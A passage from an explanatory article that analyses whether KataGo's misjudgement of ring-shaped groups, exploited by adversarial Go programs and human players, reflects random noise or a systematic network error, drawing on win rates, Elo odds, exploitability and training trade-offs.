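Tseng and colleagues separated these two effects with one position. They built a ring on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning and had their transformer program evaluate it ten times, with 512 visits each time. On average, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. That figure fell to 1.7% when they changed one stone to break the ring, and to 6.5% when they kept the original board but used 2,048 visits.

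The ten shorter searches used 5,120 visits in total, more than twice as many as the longer one, and their average was still badly wrong. Repeating the search removed some of its randomness but not the network's error. The longer search did better, presumably because it looked further ahead. The network's error could therefore be systematic even though searching corrected mistakes in Pelrine's test positions.

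Taking a vote among different programs would probably not help much either, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo share KataGo's error.

### Predictions and results

The two explanations lead to different expectations in five tests:

| Test | If the errors are noise | If the errors are systematic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attack | It works only occasionally | It keeps working | 973 wins in 1,000 games against Latest with 4,096 visits |
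| Check the direction | Rings look too safe about as often as too weak | The direction is predictable | Most known errors make rings look too safe |
| Open the ring by one stone | No consistent effect | The error disappears | The error largely disappears |
| Try other programs | Each fails in different positions | They fail in the same kind of position | All those tested misjudge rings |
| Teach the attack to a person | There is nothing general to learn | The person can win with it | Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading bot |

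Repeated wins would mean little if every game were the same. A network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so an attacker who found one freak error could replay that game indefinitely. KataGo makes this harder by choosing its moves partly at random. After a search, it picks each move with a probability proportional to

$$N(c)^{1/\tau}$$

where *N(c)* is the number of visits to the move and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. In the settings that Tseng and colleagues list, *τ* is 0.5 early in the game and 0.1 later. A move with twice as many visits as another is therefore four times as likely at first and about 1,000 times as likely later, so most of the variety comes from the opening. The attack also works without repeating an exact sequence of moves.

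The evidence about direction is the weakest of the five. The adversary wins when KataGo overrates a doomed ring, so its wins will show errors towards "safe" however KataGo judges other rings. In a completely lost position, any error in the estimated chance of winning must also be an overestimate. The report on the OGS forum that KataGo failed to kill an opponent's ring is better evidence, but it is one example, and Wu has since said that a network could also underrate a ring. The direction of the error may be predictable for each kind of ring but differ between kinds.

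The one-stone edits are much stronger evidence that the error is systematic. The error disappears when an edit opens the loop and remains when an edit leaves it closed, a pattern that random noise would be unlikely to produce.

Results from other programs show that the error is not an accident of one training run. Each program's network started from its own random weights and trained on its own games, so random errors should differ from one network to another.

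The human wins also show that the weakness can be described briefly. Wang and colleagues note that a person attacking a new program has no access to its weights or policy output, and few of its games to learn from. Such a person could not find and memorise thousands of unrelated errors, but could learn to build a ring and surround it.

### How often a novice should win

A weak player occasionally beats a strong one by luck. Under the Elo formula, a player rated *D* points below the opponent should win with probability

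$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

For a gap of 2,000 points, this is 1 in 100,001.

Wang and colleagues give the European Go Federation's rating formula and the ratings of several players and programs. If we treat the adversary's online rank of 17 kyu as a European rank, its rating is roughly 770, nearly 2,000 points below Latest without search, which is rated 2,738 on the same scale. Tseng and colleagues rate Latest with 4,096 visits at about 5,120. That is more than 4,300 points above the adversary, which would therefore be expected to win fewer than one in ten billion games.

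Even if the adversary had a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning each game by luck, it would have about a 1% chance of winning at least one of 1,000 games. It won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo's defended Latest network playing without search. Its win rates against other programs were much lower, but they also rule out luck. At the same odds, it should have won about 0.001 games in each match, but it won eight against Leela Zero and five against ELF OpenGo.

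The exact odds are uncertain, because the conversion between ranks is rough and the Elo formula may be inaccurate for such large gaps. But the conclusion would hold even if the true chance were 1,000 times higher, because the adversary would still win only about 1% of its games.

These results show that the adversary exploits a repeatable weakness, but not what the weakness is. The pass-adversary and the gift adversary also won more than 90% of their games against their main targets, and neither used rings. A high win rate also doesn't show how many rings KataGo misjudges, since the adversary needs only one kind that works.

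### Results that look like noise

Some attacks work much better against one network than another. Wang and colleagues trained separate adversaries against Latest and the older checkpoint cp127. Each adversary did better against the network it trained against, even though Latest is the stronger player. As the pass-adversary trained further against Latest, its win rate against cp127 fell from above 90% to about 22%.

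The same happened with cyclic groups. After the cyclic adversary learned to beat the May 2023 network, its win rate against Latest fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. It also won only 12.75% of its games against a KataGo network with a different design, again at 4,096 visits.

If each network is treated as one estimate in the formula above, *b* is the error that the networks share and *σ²* measures how much they differ. Both can be large, because the networks might all misjudge rings but differ in which rings they misjudge most. In that case, an adversary that trains against one network will exploit that network's own errors as well as the shared one.

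Win rates also exaggerate the differences, because an attacker has to reach the right position before it can exploit an error. The gift adversary won no games against Latest or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions it produced, according to Tseng and colleagues. Their ninth-round ring adversary, by contrast, had never trained against the December 2023 network but won 66% of its games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

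In some ko fights, KataGo's estimate jumps between nearly 0% and nearly 100% within a few moves, which looks even more like noise. But a systematic error in the network can make search results very noisy. Suppose the network rates a lost position at 99%, and the search has an even chance of finding the capture that shows this rating is wrong. The final estimate will be close to 0% if the search finds the capture and close to 99% if it doesn't. Its standard deviation will be about 50 percentage points, although the network makes the same mistake every time. Some of the swings may also be correct, since one bad move in a ko fight can change who is winning.

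### What selection can explain

The adversary looks for positions where KataGo fails, and this could make random errors look systematic. Suppose each ring position has its own fixed error, and these errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero. An attacker that could compare 1,000 positions and steer towards the most favourable one would find, on average, an error 3.2 standard deviations in its favour. KataGo would then make a large error in the same direction in every game, even though the network had no overall bias.

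Selection alone explains the other results less well. If the attacker had found the position by luck, almost any small edit might remove the error, and we would have no reason to expect the closed loop to matter. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo should also evaluate the position about as accurately as any other, because nobody selected it for their errors.

But Pelrine and Wu picked their positions by hand, so it is hard to say how large the average error is. Estimating the bias across rings in general would require a representative sample of rings and the correct result for each.

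Solvers can compute exact results for some Go positions. The one that Husna and Müller (2024) used to analyse KataGo can handle endgame puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long. It identifies the stones and territory already safe, divides the rest of the board into independent local fights, and searches each one separately. It could provide correct answers for suitable ring puzzles, but a ring often connects fights across the board, so many ring puzzles might not divide into parts small enough to solve.

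### An ideal player with small errors

In ordinary games, it can be useful to treat KataGo as a perfect player that occasionally makes a random mistake, but this approximation mispredicts how badly KataGo can lose.

The standard measure of that is exploitability, which Timbers and colleagues estimated for AlphaZero. It is the gain of the best possible response to a player over the game's minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. In symbols, the exploitability of a player *π* is

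$$\max_a u(a,\pi)-v^*$$

where *u(a, π)* is the average result of an attacker *a* against *π*, and *v\** is the minimax value from the attacker's side.

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, *v\** is zero. A perfect player then has an exploitability of 0, and a player that some opponent can always beat has an exploitability of 1. Assuming the adversary's games were split evenly between colours, its results put Latest's exploitability at about 1 without search, at least 0.95 with 4,096 visits and roughly 0.44 or more with ten million. These are lower bounds, and the last comes from only 50 games.

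Now take a perfect player that makes a random mistake with probability *ε* on each move, whatever the position. In a game that perfect play would win, it can lose only if it makes at least one mistake. Over *T* moves, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If *T* is 150 and *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the player loses at most 1.5% of those games. To lose 95% of them, it would need an error rate of at least 2%, or one mistake every 50 moves. It would make mistakes just as often against other opponents, so strong players would regularly get chances to beat it.

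Wang and colleagues describe one failure that may be closer to this model. In a position they built by hand, Black has several separate groups and can always win by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black has to reply at once. When KataGo plays the position against itself, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to make every reply correctly over a long sequence. If there were 20 such replies, a 2.5% chance of error on each would be enough to produce that loss rate.

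The cyclic attack can work even if KataGo is generally reliable, because KataGo's chance of a mistake depends on the position, and the opponent has some control over which positions arise. Its average error rate can be tiny in ordinary games and very high in games where the opponent builds a suitable ring. A rating based on ordinary games is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable KataGo is.

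### A cheap rule that is nearly always right

KataGo's handling of rings may be a sensible use of the network's capacity. Wu argues that a simple counting rule would work in more than 99.9% of games, so a correct one is probably not worth the extra capacity it would need.

The possible gain is small. If vulnerable rings decided 0.1% of games, and a better rule turned all of those games from losses into wins, the network's win rate against an equal opponent would rise from 50% to 50.1%, or about 0.7 Elo points. For ordinary play, it would be better to use the same capacity for anything that gained a full point.

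But a rule can be efficient in training and still have a systematic error. Imagine a cheap rule that is exactly right except on large rings, where it always gives a dead group a value of 1 instead of 0. Compare it with a careful rule that has no bias on any kind of group, but is slightly less precise everywhere because it leaves less capacity for other things. If rings make up 0.1% of the training examples, their mean squared errors might be:

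| | Training examples | Positions chosen by a ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap rule | 0.001 | 1 |
| Careful rule | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Training would favour the simpler rule, which has half the average error. Against an attacker who always produces a ring, the same rule is 500 times worse, because the positions it gets wrong come up much more often.

KataGo's network may have had the capacity for a better rule all along. The adversary's much smaller network judges many rings correctly, though only in a narrow range of games, and KataGo's own predictions improved quickly once its training included more rings.

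Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, because a perfect player would have both. A network of limited size might still face one. The final victim from their nine rounds of adversarial training was about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest at 4,096 visits. But they had also changed other parts of its training, including the range of rules and the use of handicap games, so the drop does not isolate the effect of learning about rings.
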